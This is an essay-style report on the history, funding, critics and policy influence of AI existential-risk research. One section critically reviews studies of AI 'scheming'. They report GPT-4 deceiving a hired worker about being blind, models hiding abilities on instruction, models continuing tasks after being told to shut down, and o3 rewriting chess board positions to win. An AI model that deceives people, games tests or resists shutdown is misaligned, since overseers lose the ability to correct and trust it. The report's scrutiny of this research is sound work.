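GovAI's research is more practical than FHI's. One report compares the cost of a data centre in the United States and in the United Arab Emirates, and finds little difference. GovAI's staff also advise AI companies on their safety policies, and Markus Anderljung helped lead the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for the most capable AI models.

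In December 2025 GovAI's Luca Righetti published an estimate of how far AI could increase the risk of bioterrorism. Righetti considered a scenario in which AI raised the share of science graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack. In that scenario, the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. These figures imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the report and reached similar central estimates, though all were very uncertain.

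This is a serious form of outside review, but an organisation that reviews its own reports usually chooses the referees and decides whether to publish, whereas a journal leaves both decisions to its editor.

### Where the others went

By 2025 Ord and several former colleagues were working at Forethought, an Oxford nonprofit unconnected to the university that studies the transition to superintelligent AI. Sandberg joined the Mimir Center, a new research institute in Stockholm. Stuart Armstrong co-founded a company that is trying to build safe AI, and Eric Drexler continued to work on AI governance. Bostrom told Ough that he had had his "fill of academia".

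Others had gone to AI companies long before FHI closed. Jan Leike and Paul Christiano both spent time at FHI and later helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method that Berkeley's researchers criticised. Leike led alignment research at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic. Ough counts dozens of former FHI staff at AI companies, think tanks and government agencies.

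### Why safety researchers bypass journals

GovAI left Oxford because of administrative rules. Researchers who experiment on AI models have further reasons to avoid universities, including the cost of computing. According to Transformer, training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas less than a decade earlier a handful of chips could train a language model. Adam Gleave, who founded the nonprofit FAR AI after leaving CHAI, says academic computer science "is not structured to support that".

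Companies also keep their best models closed. David Krueger, the Montreal professor, says many researchers believe they have to work in industry to study the most advanced systems. But some company employees told Transformer that they had little more access than academics.

A third reason is that journals and conferences are slow, which is a problem even for researchers with enough computing power. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, points out that anybody who expects human-level AI within two years may think there is no time to write papers.

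Peer review in computer science has problems of its own. Reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and so many have had ChatGPT do their reviews that the ICML conference has publicly condemned the practice. Gleave says people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter before a conference begins.

In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities had given him for not publishing at the usual venues, and not all of them concerned speed or quality. Some researchers said that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. Others said they didn't know how to write a machine-learning paper, or were too busy and didn't want to write one. The first reason explains why a small circle finds journals unnecessary, but it also gives outsiders a good reason to want them.

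### What readers gain and lose

Research posted online is free to read, and discussions on LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, are often more detailed than anything a journal prints. A reader can point out a flaw in a safety test within hours, while the model is still in use.

But the readers who reply mostly share the author's assumptions. To join the Alignment Forum, a researcher has to earn "significant trust" from its existing members, and a job in alignment is not enough. Researchers who study how computers process language complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a model do, keep rediscovering old methods. A referee from the older field could have pointed out the earlier work before they published.

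Shared fears can also influence how researchers interpret results. In 2025 a group of critics compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI system pursues hidden aims, with attempts 50 years earlier to teach apes language. The critics took the danger seriously but warned that people who expect AI to go rogue may read too much into its behaviour. Outside referees would be more likely to ask for a mundane explanation, though they would not remove that bias.

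Companies add a different problem because they can withhold research. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked research for anything unflattering. Most of their comments were about how the work would look, and some researchers avoided projects they did not expect to be allowed to publish. A former OpenAI researcher also said the company set a "much, much lower bar" for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its dangers. Journal referees can't correct this because they never see the papers a company holds back or the studies researchers decide not to start.

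## Have the arguments stood up to scholarly criticism?

Philosophers have refuted some well-known reasons for expecting AI to improve itself explosively, but nobody has refuted the prediction. Some of its defenders now predict a smaller burst of progress than Bostrom described. Other critics object to the values behind existential risk studies, or to experiments that supposedly show AI systems scheming against their makers. Several of the sharpest critics worked in the field.

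### Three waves

Beard and Torres divide the history of existential risk studies into three waves, each with its own values and methods. The transhumanist wave began with Bostrom's early papers and combined transhumanism with total utilitarianism, the view that the best future is the one with the most well-being. Bostrom sorted existential catastrophes accordingly. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out suddenly, and in a "crunch", people survive but never become more than human. Other categories covered futures in which posthumans arise but achieve little of what was possible. Beard and Torres suspect that most people, including academics, would find these aims absurd, which made it harder for researchers to work with anyone else.

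The longtermist wave came with effective altruism after 2009 and brought in most of the money. Its members did not have to be transhumanists. They chose problems by how important, neglected and solvable they were, and many put AI first for this reason, not necessarily because they thought it the most likely cause of a catastrophe. In 2015 Toby Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt redefined an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

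Researchers from disaster studies, earth science and public policy started the systems-based wave. They think it is a mistake to trace each catastrophe to a single cause. A drought, for example, becomes a famine only where people depend on one harvest and nobody can send food. In an early paper of this kind, published in 2014, Seth Baum and Itsuki Handoh asked how much change human society can absorb before it suffers irreversible harm.

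Beard and Torres point out that many researchers moved between the waves, and they don't claim that each wave replaced the one before. Around 2020, they thought perhaps a large majority of the field's scholars were still effective altruists with longtermist views. The main arguments about superintelligence come from the transhumanist wave, and longtermists funded much of the later work on them. A critic who rejects the values of both waves may therefore distrust the arguments too.

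### Whose catastrophe?

Carla Zoe Cremer, the former FHI scholar who had criticised the institute's research, developed this suspicion with Luke Kemp. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) attacks the "techno-utopian approach", their name for a mixture of transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Their main objection is that this approach defines existential risk by values most people don't hold.

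The critics' best example is a future in which humanity lives sustainably and fairly on Earth for a billion years without major technological progress. Many people would be delighted with that. But Bostrom counts a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe, so this future falls into the same category as extinction in a nuclear war.

Cremer and Kemp have less evidence about what people do believe. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They also cite a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, in which 90% of the 760 respondents were men and the median age was in the early thirties. Transhumanism is probably a minority view, but they admit that nobody knows how many members of the public would accept it if asked.

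Cremer and Kemp also criticise the field's methods. Researchers ask whether each danger could kill everyone, and Cremer and Kemp think this question favours dangers that nobody has observed. Scientists know enough about climate change to rule out many of the worst scenarios, but they can't rule out much about a machine that doesn't exist. Cremer and Kemp would rather ask how much each process adds to the overall risk, given how exposed and vulnerable people already are. A moderate volcanic eruption, for example, could do catastrophic damage if it hit infrastructure that the rest of the world relied on.

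Remedies for existential risk can also be dangerous. In a paper on the "vulnerable world", Bostrom imagined making everyone wear a tag with cameras and microphones, so that officials could stop anyone about to build a devastating weapon. Cremer and Kemp fear that a government could use such ideas to justify tyranny. They also ask why the field so rarely recommended not building a dangerous technology. Countries have shown restraint before. A 1976 treaty banned the hostile use of weather modification, which the United States had tried in Vietnam, and seems to have curbed further research.

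They propose that researchers study how likely a catastrophe is separately from how bad it would be, state their moral and factual assumptions openly, and adopt newer methods from climate science and disaster research. They also want researchers to recruit people with a wider range of views and put their policy proposals to assemblies of ordinary citizens.

Cremer and Kemp concede that an unpopular value may still be correct, and the best reply to them begins there. A defender of the field can also give up the disputed values and keep most of the worry about AI. Somebody who cares only about people alive today still has a strong reason to want to prevent AI from killing them all, and Cremer and Kemp accept that nearly everyone would want to avoid extinction. CSER's formal documents already define its subject as extinction or the collapse of civilisation. The criticism therefore damages Bostrom's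 definition, and calculations in which trillions of unborn people outweigh everyone now living, but it hardly affects the claim that AI might cause extinction.

Two of their recommendations also conflict. A worldwide ban on a technology needs inspectors who can detect violations, and for AI that could mean a good deal of surveillance. Parts of the field, most obviously MIRI, have since moved towards a ban anyway.

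Cremer and Kemp criticized the field without being excluded from it. Almost two dozen people reviewed their draft, and Beard co-edited the anthology that contains the 2024 version. But Beard and Torres think some researchers may have kept their criticisms of the field to themselves, for fear that donors would spend their money elsewhere. If they are right, there was more disagreement than the published criticism shows.

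### The argument from eugenics

Torres later joined Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on AI ethics, in a much harsher attack. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In a 2024 paper in *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres argue that the ideals behind the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) are rooted in Anglo-American eugenics. They distinguish two waves of eugenics, as Jaiswal explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025). The first aimed to improve the human stock by controlling who had children, and the second aims to do so with biotechnology.

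Gebru and Torres say that the racism and other prejudices of the eugenicists are still common in the movement to build AGI. In their view, companies talk about "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid answering for the harm their products do now. They recommend that engineers stop trying to build one system that does everything and instead build systems for well-defined tasks, which can be tested properly.

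In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply published in the magazine *Asterisk*, the writer Ozy Brennan doubts that the label explains much, because people who hold one of these beliefs often reject the others. For example, an effective altruist may worry about advanced AI without being a transhumanist. The movements did share members, many of them from the extropians' mailing list, but Turing and Good had raised the danger from intelligent machines decades before that list existed.

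The history of environmentalism suggests a stronger reply. Beard and Torres describe two pioneering books on environmental collapse, by William Vogt and Fairfield Osborn, as "dripping with racial prejudice". Soil erosion and pollution were still real problems, and Rachel Carson later wrote about pollution with much more scientific rigour. Prejudice among a field's founders is a good reason to check which dangers they noticed and whose interests they ignored, but we can't use it to judge whether an AI will resist being switched off.

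Gebru and Torres's recommendation that engineers build only systems for defined tasks doesn't depend on their historical account either. Many people who fear superintelligence also think nobody knows how to test an all-purpose system well enough, and could support the recommendation for that reason.

### Thorstad against the singularity

The philosopher David Thorstad disputes one of the field's predictions rather than its values. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024), published in *Philosophical Studies*, breaks the prediction into three parts: machines that improve themselves will become more intelligent, this growth will keep accelerating, and it will continue until the machines are so far ahead that humanity's future depends on them. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level,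 but he objects to the assumptions about growth.

These assumptions about growth are stronger than they sound. A quantity that grows by 2% a year takes almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and one that doubles every two years takes 20. In Bostrom's model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousandfold increase within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Thorstad compares this to a 1960 model of the world's population. The population had been growing faster and faster, and the model predicted that it would be infinite by 2026. The United Nations now expects growth to level off, and in 2019 it projected a peak of about 11 billion.

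He gives five reasons for doubt. The first is that such an unusual prediction needs unusually good evidence.

The second objection is that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s American regulators approved over 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, but in the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Chip makers doubled the number of transistors on a chip every two years between 1971 and 2014, but they had to spend vastly more on research to do it, because semiconductor research became 18 times less productive. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty as human ones, because the easy discoveries will already have been made.

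Third, the slowest part of a process limits its speed. If engineers make nine-tenths of a task instantaneous, the whole task becomes only ten times faster, because the remaining tenth takes as long as before. Building a chip factory is likely to be such a bottleneck. Fourth, there are physical limits, and the transistors in the best chips are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly steady gains in performance. The number of transistors in the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, an increase of about 33 million times, but few people would accept that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

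Thorstad challenged his opponents to name a measure of performance that grows exponentially. The length of the tasks AI models can complete is now a good candidate. METR reported in November 2026 that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with seven months in an estimate researchers were citing in 2025. This weakens his fifth reason, but it doesn't show that AI is causing the acceleration, because companies were also rapidly increasing the computing power they used.

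### What Chalmers and Bostrom had offered

Thorstad is most convincing when he criticizes his opponents' arguments. Chalmers had to show that gains in intelligence bring at least proportionate gains in design ability. As evidence, he compared Alan Turing with an average person. Chalmers thought the difference in intelligence between them was relatively small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important.

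Thorstad replies that Turing's example is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it can't show that the gains would continue through many rounds of improvement. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, so intelligence and design ability are not the same. These objections refute Chalmers's argument, though his conclusion might still be true.

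*Summary*, an online digest of Thorstad's paper, explains one step in Bostrom's more detailed argument. Bostrom suggested that machines' intelligence had been doubling every 18 months. If people's effort stayed constant, his equation implies that recalcitrance, the difficulty of further improvement, halved with each doubling. Once the machine did the work itself, effort would also double each time, so each doubling would take half as long as the one before. Thorstad rejects the premise that intelligence had been doubling. If exponentially better hardware has brought only steady gains in intelligence, improvement has been getting harder.

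Some of Bostrom's other reasons are plausible. For example, engineers might quickly speed up the first software copy of a human brain. But he expected those improvements to bring diminishing returns before long.

Thorstad writes that "the falsity of the singularity hypothesis should be uncontroversial", but his five reasons show only that its defenders haven't proved their case, which is all he says they show. The abstract of his 2022 working paper called the assumptions about growth "implausible". The journal version called them "undersupported", which is easier to defend.

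### A smaller explosion

The fullest reply is *Rebooting the singularity* (2025), by the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson of the Oxford nonprofit Forethought. They separate a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one, which they think is much easier to defend and almost as worrying for safety. The abstract of a talk, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, similarly describes the most extreme scenarios as "highly improbable" but treats it as credible that AI could improve itself enough in a short time to matter for safety.

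This retreat is reasonable, because a company that tests its models every few months could be in serious trouble if one became ten times more capable between tests, even if progress then stopped. But it means defenders can no longer rely on some of Bostrom's more dramatic conclusions, such as the suggestion that one project might leave everyone else too far behind to catch up within days.

Economic models have made the remaining disagreement more precise. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) accepts Thorstad's point that ideas get harder to find and calculates the conditions under which an explosion would still happen. These depend on *r*\*, a measure of the returns to research. Each 1% increase in the total research done so far changes the growth rate of AI technology by (*r*\* − 1)%. If *r*\* is 1.2, for example, the growth rate rises by 0.2% and progress keeps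 accelerating. If *r*\* is below 1, the growth rate falls and there is no explosion. Diminishing returns lower *r*\* but don't necessarily push it below 1.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) models what happens if AI researchers multiply but the supply of chips doesn't grow. In the model, φ measures how much past progress speeds up new progress, and λ measures how much extra research effort helps. If more thinking can easily replace computing power, an explosion requires only that φ + λ be greater than 1. If it can't, φ alone must be greater than 1. With φ at 0.5 and λ at 0.7, for example, there would be an explosion in the first case but not in the second, so the outcome depends heavily on how well researchers can manage without more chips.

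The evidence on these numbers is weak. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the picture mixed but says the returns to software research could plausibly be high enough. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also collected estimates, and posted their paper on the Effective Altruism Forum while they were still looking for a journal. In the comments on *rebooting the singularity*, a reader pointed out that they had given the lower end of one range as 0.082 instead of 0.82, and Kirk-Giannini agreed. The corrected range, 0.82 to 2.42, includes values on both sides of the threshold.

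The same reader questioned their assumption that doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the useful work. Kirk-Giannini imagined copying Ava, a brilliant engineer. Every copy would be as good as the original, whereas a company that hires more people must eventually settle for worse ones. The reader answered that a company of Avas would share all her blind spots. Both points seem right, and nobody knows how large either effect is.

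Even a complete refutation of the singularity hypothesis would leave other routes to disaster. For example, companies could lose control of systems that improved slowly. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) cites several writers who think critics wrongly treat the case for AI catastrophe as one chain of events that fails if any step fails.

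### Philosophers who came from outside

By the mid-2020s, philosophy journals were giving these claims fairly ordinary scrutiny. *Philosophical Studies*, a leading journal of analytic philosophy with no special interest in AI, planned a special issue on AI safety and published several papers on the subject. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (2024), which appeared in the same volume as Thorstad's article, William D'Alessandro considers the hope that an AI would be safe if it followed strict moral rules, such as a rule against harming people. He concludes that a machine could obey the standard versions of such rules and still be dangerous.

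J. Dmitri Gallow examined Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis by using decision theory to work out what an agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. Such an agent would lean towards keeping its present desires, as Bostrom said, and towards choices that leave it more options later. Gallow did not find a general tendency towards the other goals Bostrom listed, and thought the result gave Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weak support at best. This refines the thesis by showing which parts follow from rationality alone. The rest depends on what goals engineers give their machines and where they use them.

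The orthogonality thesis has changed less. Thorstad mentions in a footnote that greater general intelligence might bring better moral reasoning, which would count against the thesis if the machine also had suitable moral motivation. In adding that condition, Thorstad concedes Bostrom's main point, that understanding morality may not be enough to make a machine act morally. Philosophers have criticised the thesis without refuting it, partly because it is such a weak claim.

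According to Löhr's *Editorial of the Inaugural Volume of “Philosophy of AI”*, the new journal's first issue opens with a paper by Herman Cappelen and colleagues. They describe four ways humanity might survive, including one in which people can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Everyone dies only if all four fail. If each had an even chance of working, independently of the others, the risk would be one in 16. But they may not be independent, because a machine that is good at hiding its goals could defeat several at once.

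Some of these philosophers had ties to the field. Thorstad wrote his working paper at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which depended on funding from the same foundation as FHI. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, ran a fellowship for philosophers in 2023 and lists drafts and articles by Gallow, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini among the fellowship's results. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, who had trained at Berkeley's centre, was to edit the special issue with Kirk-Giannini. The field therefore funded some of its own scrutiny, but the criticism was real, and philosophers who had built their careers on other subjects were now taking part.

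The scrutiny is also recent and incomplete. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 survey, still says that nobody has investigated in detail the assumptions behind superintelligence and the singularity. That is a little harsh given Thorstad's paper, but fair for the first decade after Bostrom's book. The survey adds that a risk this large deserves discussion even if its probability is very low.

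### Scheming machines and signing apes

Since about 2023, much of the argument has moved from philosophy to experiments on existing models, such as tests of whether a model will "scheme" in pursuit of hidden aims. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares this research with the ape-language studies of the 1960s and 1970s. Summerfield, Luettgau and their colleagues on the paper all worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

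The ape studies began well. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been giving Nim cues without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs, in no particular order, begging for an orange. Funding for the research collapsed. Earlier researchers had been fond of their apes, reported the most impressive anecdotes and never worked out how often an ape would produce a good phrase by chance.

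Summerfield and colleagues found similar faults in studies of scheming. In one famous case, GPT-4 pretended to be blind so that a worker hired online would solve a CAPTCHA for it. A researcher had suggested the website and done the browsing, because the model couldn't, so the popular account that GPT-4 thought of the plan and carried it out alone is false.

In another study, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions and reported that it could hide its abilities. The simpler explanation is that the model followed instructions. Other researchers told models to achieve a goal at all costs, then instructed them to shut down, and some continued the task. Summerfield and colleagues suggest repeating this kind of experiment with a harmless subject. A model instructed to recommend one dessert, but then given information that another is better, might respond just as inconsistently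 without anyone considering it a threat to humanity.

The critics accept some of the results. They agree that OpenAI's o3 was cheating when it tried to rewrite the positions on the board in 74% of its games against a powerful chess program. They also note that many of the studies came with published code and data. But as far as they could tell, none of the main studies they cited as evidence of scheming had passed formal peer review.

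Safety researchers can reply that they aren't trying to prove that a model has a mind. Finding that a model can behave dangerously under unusual conditions is important even without knowing how often those conditions occur. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, who may play a gangster on stage without being violent at home. That comparison is less reassuring when the model has access to real email and bank accounts, because a model playing a blackmailer can then send real threats.

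That reply justifies the tests, but not claims about how often models scheme or what goals they have. Summerfield and colleagues criticise the evidence but leave open whether current models scheme. They propose control conditions, hypotheses stated in advance, and counts of how often each behaviour occurs. Better methods matter more now that companies act on the results, as OpenAI did when it scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra.

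## How much of the new respectability came from the universities?

The university centres probably did most to make concern about AI risk respectable between 2014 and 2018, when they helped people who worried about it get heard in government. They contributed less to the larger change after 2022, when ChatGPT let anybody see what AI could do. Officials sometimes cited the universities by name, but nobody has shown that a university's name changed a decision.

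### Two decades side by side

| Year | University centres | Advances in AI | Governments and press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–09 | Oxford opens FHI | Most researchers work on narrow tasks | A panel of leading AI researchers reports "overall skepticism" about losing control |
| 2012 | Cambridge announces CSER | Deep learning wins an image-recognition contest by a wide margin | Newspapers write about "terminator studies" |
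| 2014–15 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* | Deep learning spreads to speech and translation | Bostrom speaks at a United Nations event |
| 2016 | CHAI and the Leverhulme Centre open | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol at Go | MPs question an FHI researcher |
| 2018 | FHI wins its largest grant | OpenAI builds its first GPT model | A Lords committee sets superintelligence aside |
| 2021 | FHI's governance team leaves Oxford | Language models write fluent prose | Britain's AI strategy mentions the long-term risk |
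| 2022–24 | FHI shrinks and closes | ChatGPT and GPT-4 appear | 28 countries sign a declaration on AI |
| 2026 | CSER and CHAI continue | AI agents complete longer and longer tasks | Australia has an AI safety institute |

Official concern grew fastest after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. A year later Britain held the first AI Safety Summit, where 28 countries agreed to keep meeting about the risks, according to the think tank Policy Connect. By then FHI, the oldest of the centres, had been unable to hire freely for about three years and was in decline, which suggests that its work at the time was not the main cause of governments' concern. But ideas can take years to reach ministers, and people who read Bostrom as students in 2015 may have been advising governments by 2023.

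Even former FHI staff attribute much of the new respectability to AI's progress. Sandberg thinks the advances of the 2010s vindicated the institute's early interest in AI "to some extent", and those of the 2020s "perhaps even more". GovAI, which began as FHI's governance team, was founded on the premise that AI would probably transform the world within decades. It describes that premise as "speculative at the time" but now considers the question settled. Both have an interest in stressing what the universities achieved, so their emphasis on AI's progress carries some weight. However, their remarks concern AI's importance, and a person can accept that AI will transform the world without expecting it to kill people.

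Impressive advances in AI did not always make officials worry about extinction. In *AI in the UK* (2018), the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence considered "superintelligent machines" and decided that the real risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". This was six years into the deep-learning boom and two years after AlphaGo's victory. The committee had also received written evidence from CSER, so the academics had not persuaded it either. It did cite *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the 2018 report by FHI, CSER and others, for its warning about personalised fraudulent emails.

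The best evidence that something besides ChatGPT contributed to the new respectability comes from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The UK government's *National AI Strategy*, published that year, is largely about topics such as investment, energy and health, but it also promised to take the long-term risk of "non-aligned" general AI seriously. In the same year, FHI and CSER researchers helped to write *Future Proof*, a report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks, which Sandberg says a minister mentioned favourably in a speech. The timing fits the idea that academics influenced the strategy, but it doesn't show who added the promise.

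### The Chief Scientific Adviser's report

In November 2014, four months after *Superintelligence* came out, Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, launched an annual report on innovation and risk. Beckstead and Ord (2014), in *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, contributed a chapter to its volume of evidence. They argued that people had more to fear from their own technology than from nature. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries. If nature had a 1 in 500 chance of wiping them out in each century, their chance of lasting this long would be:

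(1 − 1/500)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1.8%

The natural risk is therefore probably smaller than that, whereas the world came close to nuclear war within a few decades of inventing the bomb.

In 2009 about 20 leading AI researchers met under the AAAI to discuss the social effects of their work. The group that considered the long term was sceptical about an intelligence explosion and wanted to tell the public that such outcomes were unlikely. This was awkward for Beckstead and Ord, who objected that the panel gave no reasons, included nobody who was worried, and used language that suggested the concern belonged to science fiction.

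They contrasted the panel with Müller and Bostrom's survey of the most-cited AI researchers, but warned that few had replied and that building AI doesn't make anyone good at predicting its effects. They mistakenly attributed an 8% chance of existential catastrophe to the "median respondent", when that figure was an average. They concluded only that the government should include the danger when looking for future risks, since nobody could rule it out.

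Two Oxford researchers had answered a professional body of AI scientists in a government publication. The volume lists their affiliation, and its editors wanted contributions from academia and industry, so an Oxford post probably helped. But the editors don't explain how they chose contributors, and they warn that the views expressed are not government policy. Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER contributed a case study, mainly about climate engineering, to the same chapter.

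### Evidence to Parliament

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into AI in May 2016, two months after AlphaGo's victory. Its *Oral evidence* (2016) gives a good idea of how respectable the subject of existential risk then was. The chair, Nicola Blackwood, began with Elon Musk's remark that developing AI was like "summoning the demon". Nick Jennings, a computer scientist representing the Royal Society, replied that general AI "much like you see in the movies" was "an extremely long way away". After questions about *Terminator* and Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, Blackwood offered to "draw us back from the apocalyptic abyss".

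FHI's Owen Cotton-Barratt then told the MPs that, in surveys, AI researchers put the chance of human-level AI in the 2020s at about 10%, and Blackwood repeated the figure in her next question. He also said that Britain had the "intellectual leadership" in studying AI's long-term effects and named the centres at Oxford and Cambridge.

That October the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee repeated this claim in its report and gave the founding of FHI and CSER as examples. This is the clearest case in which the university connection mattered, because the MPs treated the centres as evidence of British leadership. Their main source for the claim was an employee of one of the centres, although they also referred readers to a submission from two computing bodies.

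The MPs used Cotton-Barratt's views on privacy and transparency more than anything he said about superintelligence. They quoted his remark that nobody really knew "how the machine was better than the best human Go player". They listened to the Oxford researcher partly because a machine had just done something that needed explaining, so the university's reputation and advances in AI were already working together.

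Newspapers still treated the subject as funny or thrilling. Despite its headline, *Government is completely unprepared for the coming robot takeover, MPs warn* (Griffin, 2016) mostly reported the MPs' complaint that Britain had no plan for teaching workers new skills. The acting chair, Tania Mathias, made the comparison with science fiction more seriously. Business Insider's *The UK is totally unprepared for our robot future, MPs warn* quoted her as saying that "science fiction is slowly becoming science fact". She attributed this change to the technology and did not mention professors.

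Later appearances in Parliament are weaker evidence. *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2017), from the APPG for Future Generations, records a meeting where Bostrom and CSER's Shahar Avin spoke and Martin Rees presided. CSER's own researchers had helped MPs set up the group, so it was hardly an independent audience. The House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning later heard from CSER's Simon Beard, and its chair introduced him by his Cambridge post. Committees introduce most witnesses by their employer, so this doesn't show that the Cambridge name impressed anyone.

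### The United Nations and a prime minister

Bostrom spoke at United Nations headquarters in New York in October 2015. Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom sets out threats from future technologies at UN meeting* (2015) makes clear that this was a side event held during the General Assembly's session, though Sandberg writes that the UN invited Bostrom to address the Assembly. Georgia's diplomats organised the event with UNICRI, the UN's crime and justice research institute, and about 130 people came.

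The event was mainly about national plans for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. UNICRI's *CBRN National Action Plans* (2015) explains that terrorists might use autonomous machines to deliver such materials. Bostrom went further and told the diplomats that the biggest threats to human survival this century would come from future technologies.

Slides by UNICRI (2016) list Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, as speakers from "academia". The organisers evidently saw them as representatives of the universities, but did not require speakers to hold a university post, since they invited someone from 1QBit, a computing company, to a similar discussion the following October. Gizmodo called Bostrom and Tegmark prominent experts, and Bostrom had also written a bestseller by then. Their university posts, their reputation as experts or Bostrom's book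 could each explain the invitation.

Boris Johnson, then prime minister, compared humanity to a 16-year-old in *PM speech at the UN General Assembly* (2021). He quoted "the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord", who had written in *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, that "we are just old enough to get ourselves into serious trouble". Johnson presumably thought that "Oxford philosopher" would impress his audience, or at least tell them who Ord was.

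But Johnson was talking about climate change, and he mentioned AI only once, as a way of producing more food. He also quoted Sophocles and referred to Kermit the Frog, so a quotation in one of his speeches is not strong evidence of influence on policy. Johnson had come across Ord's way of thinking about extinction, but Ord's warning about AI apparently made no difference to the speech.

### Former staff in government and industry

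The universities' influence may have spread further through people than through quotations. Sandberg says several of FHI's junior researchers went on secondment to the government to advise on technology. When Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes, they also hired people from this circle, including Paul Christiano, who had spent time at FHI.

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives technical expertise as a reason for hiring Christiano. It describes such expertise as one of the institutes' basic features and presents him as a pioneer of training models on human feedback. It likewise introduces Geoffrey Irving, whom the British institute recruited, by his research on AI safety. Neither description mentions a centre for existential risk. Christiano would probably have been an attractive candidate even if he had never visited Oxford.

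The same doubt applies to the graduates of Berkeley's centre who joined OpenAI and Google DeepMind. AI companies want people with machine learning doctorates from leading departments, whatever their views on extinction. The centre may still have influenced the companies by changing what its students chose to work on, but nobody seems to have compared its students with similar ones elsewhere.

The centres also tried to win over AI researchers directly. Sandberg says FHI's staff began to publish at AI conferences partly because practitioners doubted that AI safety was a real science. By 2021 the big conferences regularly held workshops on the subject, according to *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021), which still called it a "nascent research community" with no independent conference. Extinction was a less welcome topic. In 2020 *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety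 (ARCHES)* reported that no technical research agenda its authors knew of discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length. Some of safety research's new respectability therefore came from work that hardly mentioned extinction.

### Famous names and public opinion

Officials who wanted to show that serious people were worried often named celebrities. Lord Clement-Jones, who chaired the 2018 Lords committee, began SCL's *AI*, his account of the committee's work, with Musk and Stephen Hawking. Blackwood had quoted both men in 2016.

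The effect of Musk's and Hawking's fame is hard to separate from that of the universities. Musk recommended Bostrom's book, Hawking advised CSER, and Russell co-wrote the article from which Blackwood quoted Hawking. Academics helped supply the arguments, but Musk and Hawking brought an audience that no new research centre could have reached.

Some of the respectability also came from nonprofits and donors. In January 2015 many recognised AI experts signed an open letter, organised by the Future of Life Institute, calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) lists the letter among the milestones in the debate, along with Bostrom's book and the founding of CSER. The institute also joined FHI and CSER in their written evidence to the 2016 inquiry. Navaie cites Ahmed and colleagues' study of the AI safety community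 on the "outsized policy sway" of a fairly small group. If that is right, some of the influence that looks academic came from a network that the academics belonged to.

The public is now worried too. In September 2026 Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64% of American adults held that view. Very few of these people can have read a paper from Oxford or Berkeley. Many had used AI, and they could also have picked up the worry from films, the news or AI companies' warnings.

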